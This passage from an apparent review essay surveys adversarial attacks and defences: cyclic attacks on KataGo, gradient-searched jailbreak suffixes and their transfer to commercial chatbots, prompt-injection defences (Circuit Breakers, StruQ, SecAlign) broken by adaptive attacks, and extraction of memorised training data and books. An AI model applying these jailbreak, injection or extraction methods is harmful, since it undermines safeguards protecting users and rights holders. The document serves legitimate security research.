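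The cyclic attack also still worked, and a retrained version of it won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, Wu added positions from both this attack and the gift attack to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues responded with another adversary, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 network even at 65,536 visits. The rings in its games were larger and more elongated than those in the original attack.

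A 56% win rate is worse for an attacker than 97%, especially since KataGo was searching sixteen times as much. Tseng and colleagues infer that the retraining made attacks more complicated and perhaps reduced the range of attacks that work. But after a year and a half of training on rings, KataGo still lost most of its games to an opponent that used them.

### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

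KataGo's developer had to preserve its normal play, and the special positions made up a tiny share of its training, so a more determined effort might succeed. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried iterated adversarial training, a turn-based version of the min-max contest from image classification. For nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. When KataGo was training, 18% of its games were against the adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play.

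Each defender learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, usually winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also still beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But it rarely won 100% of games, which is surprising for a superhuman program facing an opponent with a poor overall strategy.

The ninth adversary, which trained against the final defender, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Its total training used 26% as much computation as the defender's, but the defender's total includes everything it had learned about Go. Within the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Learning to resist a known attack therefore takes relatively little computation, but the defender has to do it again for each new attack.

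The researchers also trained a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate defenders, as a real attacker probably would not have. Trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, it won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training stopped helping. A second separate adversary also failed at high visit counts. These failures are the best evidence that the nine rounds helped, because the original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at high visit counts.

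The nine adversaries from the rounds and the two separate ones all used rings. The rings varied in size and position, and the adversary's stones inside them formed different shapes. What KataGo learned from one kind of ring carried over poorly to the next, even though these differences are subtle to a human player and hardly affect how difficult the attack is for a human to stop.

### A different kind of network

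David Wu theorized that KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups because it counts their liberties more than once. KataGo at that time used a convolutional network, in which each point on the board exchanges information only with its immediate neighbours at each step. To count the liberties of a large group, such a network might learn to pass a running total from stone to stone. This works if the group is a line or has branches, because the total eventually reaches an end. In a ring, the total can return to where it started, and the network can count the same liberties again. A ring with three liberties would seem to have six after a second lap, so a group in serious danger would look safe.

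The theory fits several observations. When Wu edited positions to break the ring but left the other important features alone, KataGo consistently stopped misjudging them. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal signals on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The signals were similar up to a certain layer, where a few diverged sharply. Training on cyclic positions had changed those same few signals.

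The convolutional design might have been the cause of the problem, so Tseng and colleagues replaced it with a vision transformer, a network that can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. They trained it from scratch on games it played against itself. They estimated that it matched the best human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

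The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits per move. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78%, even though the transformer was using 65,536 visits per move.

Wu had said beforehand that he did not know whether a transformer would do better. The result counts against the idea that only convolutional networks have trouble with rings, but it is consistent with a second part of his explanation. He estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. A method of counting that fails on rings is therefore right nearly all the time, and training puts little pressure on the network to find a better one. Wu also pointed out that rings come in an enormous number of tactical varieties. Any one adversary will probably settle on the first variety that works, which leaves many others for the next adversary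 to find.

### Is self-play to blame?

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability. The vulnerable programs had two obvious things in common, convolutional networks and training by self-play, and the transformer experiment largely ruled out the first. A program that plays only copies of itself faces opponents that have the same strengths and evaluate positions the same way. If neither side has learned to attack a ring, neither will exploit the other's rings, and the mistake of building them can persist through millions of games.

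This argument works by elimination, and it doesn't rule out a fault in deep learning more generally. A later experiment also shows that self-play isn't necessary for the weakness. For *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained a convolutional network on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. The network then played the original cyclic adversary from 24 positions with a ring already on the board, and lost about 70% of the games. A simpler explanation, which fits Wu's account, is that neither human games nor self-play games contain enough rings to learn from.

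If so, the remedy would be a much wider variety of opponents. Tseng and colleagues suggest more efficient ways to generate attacks, or training methods that maintain a population of competing strategies. Related methods have worked in poker and the board game Stratego. They think a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, and Wang and colleagues also thought it plausible that much more adversarial training could make KataGo impractical to exploit. Neither team showed that this would work. The nine rounds suggest that the collection would have to be very large, unless someone finds a way to make the program learn more from each example.

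### KataGo since 2024

Ju and colleagues also built a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. It lost about 24% of its games from the same ring positions, down from 70%. But the adversary had trained only against KataGo, so this was a static attack, a kind that earlier defences had also resisted. The new network still evaluated rings poorly. Its predictions of who would end up owning each point had an average squared error of 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network. Predicting "undecided" for every point would have given an error of about 1.

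KataGo has now moved to transformers. According to its public training site, the first official release to support them came out in July 2026, and the main training run began switching its self-play to them in late August. By autumn a transformer was the strongest network on the site, and the developers believed training problems were still limiting the new networks.

Nobody appears to have published an attack trained against KataGo's networks from 2025 or 2026. The new transformers may well be harder to beat than the one Tseng and colleagues built, which had far less training and none on cyclic positions. Tseng and colleagues did not rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would solve the problem. The site's strength ratings can't show whether the new networks resist attack, because the ratings come from games between KataGo networks. KataGo was already rated superhuman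 when a program that loses to amateurs was beating it 97% of the time.

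## Chatbots attacked by automated search, and defences trained to resist it

KataGo's opponents could only make legal moves, whereas a chatbot's user can type anything. Even so, in early 2023 the computer searches that easily fooled image classifiers had almost no success with text, although people were jailbreaking chatbots by hand.

### From pictures to text

Carlini and colleagues tested two published search methods that tried to make a model produce a toxic phrase by changing up to 30 tokens of a conversation. The better method succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an old model without safety tuning, but only 8% of the time on Vicuna, an open chatbot tuned to avoid toxic language. The low rate doesn't show that Vicuna is secure, because the same method also failed most tests in which the researchers already knew that a working input existed. It solved 11% of them, and 31% when it could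 change ten times as many tokens, even though these tests used GPT-2, the easier target.

The team then attacked open models that accept pictures as well as text. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether that helps, but no word is slightly to one side of "dog". With pictures, the standard attack on image classifiers worked every time, on every model tested. One model, Mini GPT-4, came in two versions, one tuned on instructions and one tuned with human feedback, and both gave way after changes of about the same size. (The researchers started from random noise and put no limit on the changes, so these were not the invisible alterations of the classifier attacks.)

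These models turn a picture into numbers of the same kind they use for words. If some of those numbers could make a tuned model misbehave, some sequence of real words might do so too. Carlini and colleagues therefore conjectured that a better search would find text that makes text-only models misbehave.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, confirmed this in July, with Carlini and Nasr among the team. Their attack adds a suffix to a harmful request and looks for the suffix that solves

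minimise over s: −log p(y | x, s).

Here x is the request, s is the suffix (20 tokens, usually near-nonsense), and y is the opening of a compliant answer, which agrees to help and restates the request. The quantity p is the probability that the model begins its reply with y. The attack relies on the model's tendency to continue an answer in the way it has begun, so the formula contains none of the harmful content.

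The search uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for each token in the suffix, tries several hundred of the resulting suffixes, keeps the best one and repeats. An older method, AutoPrompt, differed mainly in picking a single position in advance at each step. That difference had a large effect. When the goal was to make Vicuna output an exact harmful sentence, AutoPrompt succeeded 25% of the time and the new search 88%.

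The researchers also searched for a single suffix that worked on 25 requests, by adding up the loss over all of them. A suffix found this way on Vicuna worked on 98% of 100 requests not used in the search. One found on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had tuned more thoroughly, worked on 84%.

They then searched on several open models at once and tried the suffixes on commercial ones. These are the shares of 388 harmful requests that each model attempted to answer:

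| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| At least one of four suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

PaLM 2's answers varied, so it had eight chances to fail on each prompt, which somewhat inflates its failure rates. When the suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request, after which nearly all the attacks worked.

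All five commercial models are now obsolete. Zou and colleagues had shown the companies the exact strings before publication, so they wrote on their project page that they expected those strings to stop working. They also wrote that they doubted developers could ever fully patch the underlying behaviour.

### How far the suffixes really transferred

These results suggested a systematic weakness, since an accident in one model's training can't easily explain why a string found on a small open model also works on the products of three different companies. But Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, and Carlini, in a 2023 talk called *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, described it as "an unintended ChatGPT surrogate". That could explain the high rate on GPT-3.5, though not the results on PaLM 2 or Claude 1.

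Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested whether adversarial suffixes found on one model work on others, using 13 open models. They counted only the increase in harmful answers that a suffix caused, because some models answered harmful requests without one. Suffixes found on Vicuna often worked on a few other models, but had almost no effect on the six that developers had tuned by preference optimisation, which trains a model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Suffixes didn't even transfer between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

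The same six models were also hard to attack directly. After as much as 24 hours of searching on Llama-2-13B-Chat itself, the suffixes raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points. Models trained only to copy good answers failed much faster. In one experiment, the researchers trained a base model on Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers. The copy refused harmful requests about as reliably as the preference-tuned models did, but it lacked the original's resistance to attack, and the search broke it within the first few steps.

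This is evidence that the way a developer tunes a model matters, but it doesn't establish that preference optimisation helped. Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with preference optimisation, and attacks broke it as quickly as an otherwise identical model trained by copying examples. Human testers had also attacked several of the robust models extensively during development, so the amount and quality of the safety data may explain much of the difference.

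The two papers do not contradict each other. Meade and colleagues reproduced the earlier results on the models that both teams had tested, including GPT-3.5, although they saw little transfer to GPT-4. Their overall findings differed because they tested a wider range of models. They also used a stricter automatic judge of harmfulness than the original study's text matching, and they did not claim that no suffix can transfer to the robust models.

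The 2023 strings are therefore weak evidence for a single flaw that one input can exploit everywhere. Each model may still have some input that breaks it, even if the inputs differ, and later attacks support this for the families that had seemed robust. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) summarises work by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which simple jailbreaks, adapted to each target, got past leading models of the Llama, Claude and GPT families. In tests of the next defence, Llama 3, Meta's successor to Llama 2, also failed often when Meta's safety tuning was its only protection.

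### Training a model to resist

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to build a defence that didn't have to be designed for particular attacks. They reasoned that a model has to pass through certain internal states to write a harmful answer, whatever trick is used, so they aimed to disrupt those states.

Their method compares the internal signals of the original model, r, with those of the model in training, r′. It uses harmful answers h and harmless text b, and minimises

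c₁ · max(0, cos(r(h), r′(h))) + c₂ · ‖r(b) − r′(b)‖.

The cosine is 1 when two sets of signals point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term pushes the model's signals on harmful answers away from their old direction until they are at right angles to it. The second term keeps the signals on harmless text where they were. Training begins with most of the weight on the first term (c₁) and gradually shifts it towards the second (c₂). A model trained this way may start a harmful answer, but then switches to a refusal or gibberish.

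For models that already refuse well, such as Llama 3, the researchers removed the harmful requests from the training data and kept only the answers. Otherwise, the training would have targeted the model's states when it was about to refuse, rather than the states they needed to disrupt.

The defence, which its developers called "attack-agnostic", cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 38.1% to 3.8% across nine attacks and a test without any attack. The success rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5% for the suffix search, and from 84.9% to 3.3% for attacks that supply the first words of the model's answer. Scores on ordinary tasks barely changed.

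Prompt injection needs a different defence, because the planted instruction may be harmless in itself. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) tries to adapt a fix from telephone networks. Early networks sent control signals over the same line as the caller's voice, so a toy whistle that produced the right note could get its owner free calls. Phone companies fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. In StruQ, a program places the user's instruction and the outside material in separate sections, marked by reserved tokens, and deletes anything in the material that imitates the markers.

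The model still has to learn what the sections mean, so StruQ's developers fine-tuned it on ordinary examples, in which it should follow the instruction, and on examples in which it should ignore a second instruction hidden in the data section. Hand-written attacks then succeeded less than 2% of the time. The success rate fell from 97% to 9% for an attack in which a language model keeps revising the injection, and from 97% to 58% for the suffix search. The developers said that StruQ was not yet fully secure.

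*SecAlign* (2024) went further by training on pairs of answers. Suppose a user asks for a recipe and the outside material, besides naming a dish, asks about the history of yoga. The model learns to prefer the recipe, w, to an answer about yoga, l. For an input x, it minimises

−log σ( β log [π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)] − β log [π(l|x) / π₀(l|x)] ).

Here π is the probability the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability the original model gave to it, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as training raises the probability of w relative to that of l.

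Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that no attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, succeeded against a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained with SecAlign. But the model completed only 6.2% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 59.8% before training. SecAlign had always put the planted instruction at the end of the material, and the model had learned to ignore whatever came last, which in many agent tasks is the user's real request.

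Meta SecAlign therefore put about half of the planted instructions at the beginning. It also took the example answers from the model itself rather than from an older one, so that training would change little besides the model's resistance to injections. The new model completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks, more than the original model, though this gain seems peculiar to that Llama model, and other models lost a point or two. Only 1.9% of the ready-made attacks succeeded against the new model, down from 14.7% for the original. In a separate test, the suffix search had a success rate of 47.1% against the new model, compared with 98.1% against the unprotected model.

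### The retest

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) raised the first doubts about Circuit Breakers within a month. It tested an attack that changes the numbers representing the input words inside the model. The original evaluation had included an attack of this kind, which succeeded 9.6% of the time against Llama 3. After a few simple changes, the attack succeeded every time. It requires setting the model's internal numbers directly, which nobody can do through a chat window, so the result did not show whether an attack using ordinary text would also work.

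In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published tests of twelve defences. Three of them, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign, train the chatbot itself. The other nine rely on added prompts, filters or hidden checks, so only the results for the first three are direct evidence of what tuning can do.

The researchers used four kinds of attacker, choosing for each defence the ones that seemed most likely to succeed. They ran the first, a gradient search like that of 2023, against only one defence. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which proposed an attack, received the response and a score, and tried again up to five times in each of 32 sessions per goal. The third was an evolutionary search that kept a pool of candidate attacks and used a language model to rewrite the promising ones. The fourth was the crowd of more than 500 people, who competed for $20,000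 in prizes and could watch the target agent's actions as it responded.

| Defence | Attack success its developers reported | Success of adaptive attack in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 3.8% on average (Llama 3) | 100% |
| StruQ | Under 2% for hand-written attacks, 58% for suffix search | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% on a static test | 96% |

The language-model attacker beat Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and the evolutionary search beat Meta SecAlign, on a selection of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The successful attacks that Nasr and colleagues print are in readable English, unlike the strings of 2023. Most of the printed attacks from the language-model attacker posed as instructions from the system's operator. StruQ uses separate sections to stop outside material from passing as instructions, but the model still had to distinguish the two and failed to do so.

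*Revisiting JBShield* describes another attack, in which Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that produced a harmful answer while keeping the model's internal signals indistinguishable from those on harmless text. These inputs regularly defeated the best defences that work on internal signals. The result bears on the reasoning behind Circuit Breakers, since it means a model can reach a harmful answer without passing through a recognisably harmful state, at least when an attacker is looking for a way around the defence.

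### Fixed attacks and attacks inside the training loop

Nasr and colleagues have a specific explanation for these failures. A developer who trains on a fixed list of attacks a₁ to a_K solves

min over θ of the average of L(θ, aₖ) over the list,

where θ stands for the model's internal numbers and L for how badly it responds. The attacks stay the same while the model changes. Once it handles everything on the list, training has nothing left to teach it, however many other attacks would still work.

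The alternative is the min-max training used on image classifiers, in which the developer repeatedly searches a set A of attacks for the one most damaging to the current model. Nasr and colleagues credit only this kind of training with meaningful robustness.

The diagnosis fits StruQ and Meta SecAlign well, since both were trained on injections written in advance. It fits Circuit Breakers less neatly, because its developers offered it as an alternative to adversarial training and trained it on harmful answers rather than attacks. But like the other two, it was trained without any search for inputs on which the new behaviour breaks down.

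Developers who search for attacks during training must still choose which kinds of attack to search for. Zou, Phan and colleagues also tested R2D2, a Mistral model that an overlapping team had trained against the suffix search. That search succeeded against R2D2 only 7.8% of the time, but two attacks in which language models write the prompts succeeded 59.9% and 68.7% of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, lists overfitting to the training attacks as the main limitation of this approach. It recommends testing a trained model both on kinds of attack left out of its training and on new attacks aimed at that model, because a defence may pass one test and fail the other.

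The other obstacle has been the amount of computation required. Ten search steps produce a useful attack on a small photograph. The 2023 text search needed 256,000 queries to find one suffix, so a single pass over 10,000 training examples would take more than 2.5 billion queries, and many of the suffixes would be out of date by the end. This helps explain why developers of language-model defences kept using fixed lists years after image researchers had learned not to.

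### Were the attackers unrealistically strong?

A developer could fairly object that few real attackers resemble those in the retest. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power and said they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how hard it was to break. They gave their language-model attacker the section of each paper explaining the defence. Its scores against Circuit Breakers and StruQ were also based partly on the probability that the target model assigned to the desired text, which a chat window doesn't show.

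The objection is partly right about these two defences. The retest shows that a well-equipped attacker can break them, but it gives little evidence of how they would fare against a casual one. A defence that stops most amateurs is worth having, provided nobody claims it does more.

For Meta SecAlign the objection is much weaker. The evolutionary search relied on the target's visible behaviour and was limited to 800 queries per scenario. The extra training reduced the attacker's success rate only from 100% to 96%, and raised the median number of queries in a successful attack from 14, for the unprotected Llama model, to 37. Someone who plants an injection on a web page may not be able to watch a stranger's agent respond to it, but Meta SecAlign's weights are public, so an attacker can test attacks on a private copy.

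GPT-5 Mini, a commercial OpenAI model, did better without any added defence. None of the static attacks worked on it, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios, with a median of 58 queries. Nasr and colleagues expected a larger budget to raise this rate but didn't test it. The result suggests that some models are considerably harder to attack than the academic defences in the same study.

The human attackers were much less effective individually than as a group. Among participants who attempted all 29 scenarios used to compare people with the evolutionary search, the best succeeded in 75%. Individual submissions usually failed. In one scenario with a prompt-based defence, fewer than 1% of submissions against GPT-5 Mini worked. Each of those successes was a fluke in the sense that any single attempt was unlikely to work, but an attacker can keep trying.

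A company that runs its own service can notice repeated failed attempts and close the attacker's account. Deployed systems may therefore be safer than these tests suggest, though tuning would not be the reason.

### Defences since the retest

Papers on newer defences report that they resist adaptive attacks. The most striking figures are in *SecOPD* (2026), by members of the group that built StruQ and Meta SecAlign. This defence uses on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers during training and receives feedback on each piece of an answer rather than a single verdict on the whole. The developers tested it with PISmith, an attack that other researchers had built using reinforcement learning. On Qwen3.6-27B, an open model released in April 2026, PISmith succeeded 94.0% of the time against Meta SecAlign and 9.0% against SecOPD. The model's performance on ordinary tasks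 stayed within a few percentage points of the original.

By contrast, AgentDojo's ready-made attacks succeeded at similar rates against the two defences, 5.5% for Meta SecAlign and 4.7% for SecOPD. A developer who had tested only with these attacks would have had little reason to choose between a model that fails nearly every time against automated search and one that usually resists it.

*SecPO* (2026), from an overlapping team, generates attacks during training, as the SecAlign paper had suggested two years earlier. For each training example, one language model proposes several injections, the model in training responds to them, and another language model judges which came closest to working. The first model uses that injection to propose the next round, and the model in training then learns to resist the result. This takes far less computation than the 2023 search. Training an 8-billion-parameter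 Llama model took 18 hours on 16 high-end chips.

SecPO comes closest so far to applying the lesson of image classifiers to prompt injection. Its developers also released the injections it generated, and report that other people can get significant security by training on that fixed set. Using the set is convenient, but it brings back the weakness of a fixed list, because the attacks were optimised against someone else's model.

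These results give good reason to think that tuning can do more than it did in 2025, but they do not yet show how much more. SecOPD appeared in August 2026 and SecPO in October, and the evidence for each comes from its own developers. Schwinn and Geisler needed a month to overturn one of the Circuit Breakers results, and Nasr and colleagues published their attack on Meta SecAlign three months after the defence first appeared. A 9% success rate under one strong attack also sets only an upper limit on security, because a different attack may do better.

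Other recent work tries to detect attacks instead of training the chatbot to resist them. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports stable performance against several attacks that adapt to the detector's responses. But most of these attacks are general-purpose methods from earlier papers, and Nasr and colleagues had already criticised tests that use attacks not tailored to the defence.

Even a defence that holds against every text attack may fail on other kinds of input. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues report that a new attack using images succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B after Meta SecAlign training, which had used only text injections.

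## ChatGPT and the extraction of memorised training data

When a tuned chatbot stops producing some kind of output, it is hard to tell whether the tuning removed the ability or only made it harder to elicit. Memorised text allows an unusually clear test, because a model that reproduces a long passage of its training data word for word must contain that passage in some form, however it normally behaves.

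Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, set out to measure how much training text an attacker could recover through prompts alone. They called a passage x from the training data extractably memorised if someone who cannot see that data can write a prompt p such that

Gen(p) = x,

meaning that the model outputs x exactly. Earlier studies had left a wide gap between what models stored and what attackers could get. Many models could complete about 1% of their training text when researchers supplied the words that came just before it. Yet an attack on GPT-2 had recovered only about 600 passages, largely because researchers had to check each candidate by hand with web searches.

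### Recognising training text

OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's training data, so Nasr and colleagues merged four public collections of training text into a nine-terabyte substitute that they could search quickly. They counted a match only when at least 50 consecutive tokens of ChatGPT's output (roughly 37 words) appeared there verbatim. They had found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations, in news articles too recent to be in the training data, and they doubled that length to be safe.

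This check misses a lot of memorised text. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs and found 150 of them, but their own collection contained only 70.

All the models with downloadable weights that the researchers tested emitted some training text. Matches made up between 0.03% and 1.4% of their tokens. ChatGPT, which then ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, seemed to leak less than any of them. When the researchers prompted it with random scraps of text, only 0.02% of its tokens belonged to a match.

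When given the word-repetition prompt, the model eventually stopped repeating the word and produced text that resembled raw web pages. Much of this text was nonsense, but some was training data. The prompt raised the rate of matches with training data about 150-fold. In the strongest version of the attack, more than 5% of the output was verbatim training text, according to *Extracting training data from ChatGPT*.

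The researchers spent $200 on query fees and recovered over 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and found memorised examples in 16.9%. They estimated that an attacker with more money could recover about a gigabyte, but this figure is rough because they assumed that ChatGPT's memorisation follows the same curve as a much smaller model's.

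### What tuning had hidden

The researchers now had passages they knew ChatGPT had memorised, so they could check whether an ordinary test would have detected them. They took the 1,000 longest, gave the model everything except the last 50 tokens, and asked for the rest. It completed 3.5% of them exactly and came close on another 4%. In more than 90% of cases, it failed to produce words it had already produced under attack.

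Nasr and colleagues repeated the test on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions but not to hold conversations. It completed 75% of the same passages. OpenAI had probably tuned the two models on different data, so the text both models reproduced must have come from pretraining and survived the tuning. The researchers suggest that it survived because a model may need several full passes through new data to forget memorised text, and fine-tuning is usually far shorter than pretraining.

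A developer who ran the standard tests on the finished chatbot would therefore have concluded that it had memorised very little, although it leaked more training data than any other model in the study. The researchers recommend testing the base model, the tuned model and the complete product.

### The patch and the next exploit

On 30 August 2023, the team told OpenAI about the attack, and they published it 90 days later. When a reporter then tried to repeat it, ChatGPT refused, according to 404 Media's *Google researchers attack convinces ChatGPT to reveal its training data*. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* describes a warning that such requests might break OpenAI's rules, although the published terms did not mention repeating words. Dropbox's *Bye Bye Bye* describes the change as filtering repeated tokens.

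The researchers had expected the attack to be easy to patch. OpenAI could train the model to refuse such requests or filter them out, but the memorised passages would stay in the weights either way.

Judged by this exploit alone, the weakness could reasonably have been called a quirk of one product. The exploit worked on none of the other commercial models the team tried, and only with words that ChatGPT reads as a single token. An early Llama model also went off task when it repeated a token many times, but it emitted no training data. The researchers suspect that the repetition acted like the marker that separates documents during pretraining, so the model behaved as if a new document were starting.

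But the same group soon found other ways to extract training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that undo a model's tuning and that recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and similar products. One of them uses the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sells to customers. Cooper, who worked on both studies, explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) that the extra training weakened the model's safety tuning, after which it output pieces of New York Times articles from its original training data. Because the customer ends up with an altered copy of the model, this attack is little evidence of what other users will see, but it does show that the text was still in the model.

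### Whole books

ChatGPT's 2023 model is long obsolete, and the passages it leaked were mostly short. Later researchers have tried to recover entire books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorised most books, in whole or in part. One exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which could reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when given only its first few words.

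That was a base model, without a chatbot's tuning or filters. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used a jailbreak that resends a request with small random changes until one version works.

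To measure success, they added up the words in near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, in the right order, and divided by the length of the book. Their best results for the Harry Potter novel were:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
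| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Each row is a single run with settings chosen for that model, so the table doesn't rank the models by risk. The book was also easy to extract. Most of the other runs on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced over 94% of *1984*.

GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter. It sometimes accepted a request that it had rejected earlier, so the researchers tried again with the opening of each chapter. They stress that the model may have memorised the rest even when it refuses to continue. Their procedure still worked on some of the systems when the 90-day disclosure period ended in December 2025. All four models have since been superseded.

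### A disputed figure

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuning could make GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. They used one author's novels to train the models to turn plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of other books. Models trained on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 unrelated authors.

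The measure counts a word of the book as recovered if it is part of a run of five or more words that also appears in any of 100 outputs per excerpt. GPT-4o averaged 7.4% before the extra training. Afterwards, the three models averaged 48.5% on books by authors other than Murakami.

Cooper argues that five words are far too few to rule out coincidence, and that the summaries contain names, events and even phrases that a capable model could reassemble. The recovered fragments are also scattered, and writing the summaries requires a copy of the book. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500.

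The objection to short matches has experimental support. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compare each suspected passage with N similar passages that the model cannot have seen. They score every passage by how readily the model generates it, and calculate

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

If none of 999 unseen passages scores as high as the suspected one, p is 0.001, and memorisation is a much better explanation than luck. They also tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on 10-token endings (about seven or eight words) from Wikipedia. The model completed unseen endings about 24% as often as endings from its training data, so a study that counted every such match as memorisation would include many false positives.

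Liu and colleagues break down their results by match length. On books by other authors, 76.6% of the recovered words were in matches of five to nine words and only 5.6% in matches of 50 words or more. These longer matches cover roughly 3% of an average book, but they cover 68.9% of *Coraline* with GPT-4o and 41.6% of *Sapiens* with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine. The paper also uses comparisons with unrelated books to estimate the level expected by chance, which is well below its results. Cooper wanted a stricter control, in which the whole procedure is run on books published after the models were trained.

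So the headline figure probably overstates how much of a typical book the models have memorised. The most useful result for judging tuning comes from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in base and tuned versions. The base model scored up to 92.0%, with verbatim passages of up to 2,680 words. The tuned version scored between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on Murakami's novels, it scored between 49.7% and 80.3%. Short matches inflate all of these scores somewhat, and training on novels may have made the model better at guessing a novelist's wording. Still, the pattern matches what the 2023 team found in ChatGPT using a much stricter test.

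### How rare, and is it a bug?

OpenAI's phrase "a rare bug" fairly describes ordinary use. ChatGPT normally emits memorised training data at a rate of 0.02%, or one token in 5,000. The 2023 team guessed that people had spent more than a billion hours with ChatGPT, apparently without anyone noticing how much training data it could emit. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's longest match with any of the 81 books Liu and colleagues tested was 26 words.

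However, these figures depend heavily on the prompt and the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 each reproduced more than 70% of a famous novel when someone supplied the opening and kept asking for more.

"Bug" is harder to defend because it suggests an isolated fault, and the 2023 team found memorisation in every model family it studied. Larger models generally emitted more memorised text. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies" of what they learn from (quoted by Liu and colleagues), and Google made a similar claim. But a model that can output nearly all of a novel from its opening words has encoded that novel in some form, though courts may disagree about what counts as a copy. A German court has ruled that such encoding can itself infringe copyright, a decision that was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote.

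### What removal would take

The surest remedy is to leave the text out of pretraining. Ahmed and colleagues tried their procedure on a novel published in July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models, and it failed every time. Leaving out a well-known book takes more than deleting one file. Liu and colleagues found many of their recovered passages in public collections of web text, often slightly altered, and the books with the most online reader ratings tended to be the most memorised. A developer would have to find those copies too, and then retrain the model.

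Deduplication is a milder measure, in which the developer removes repeated documents so that the model sees each one less often. The 2023 team compared versions of Pythia, a family of open research models, trained with and without it. They recovered 1.28 million different 50-token sequences from a billion tokens of output by the larger ordinary model, and 1.31 million from the deduplicated version. They think the method was too coarse and left too many partial repeats in the data, in which case a finer method might do better.

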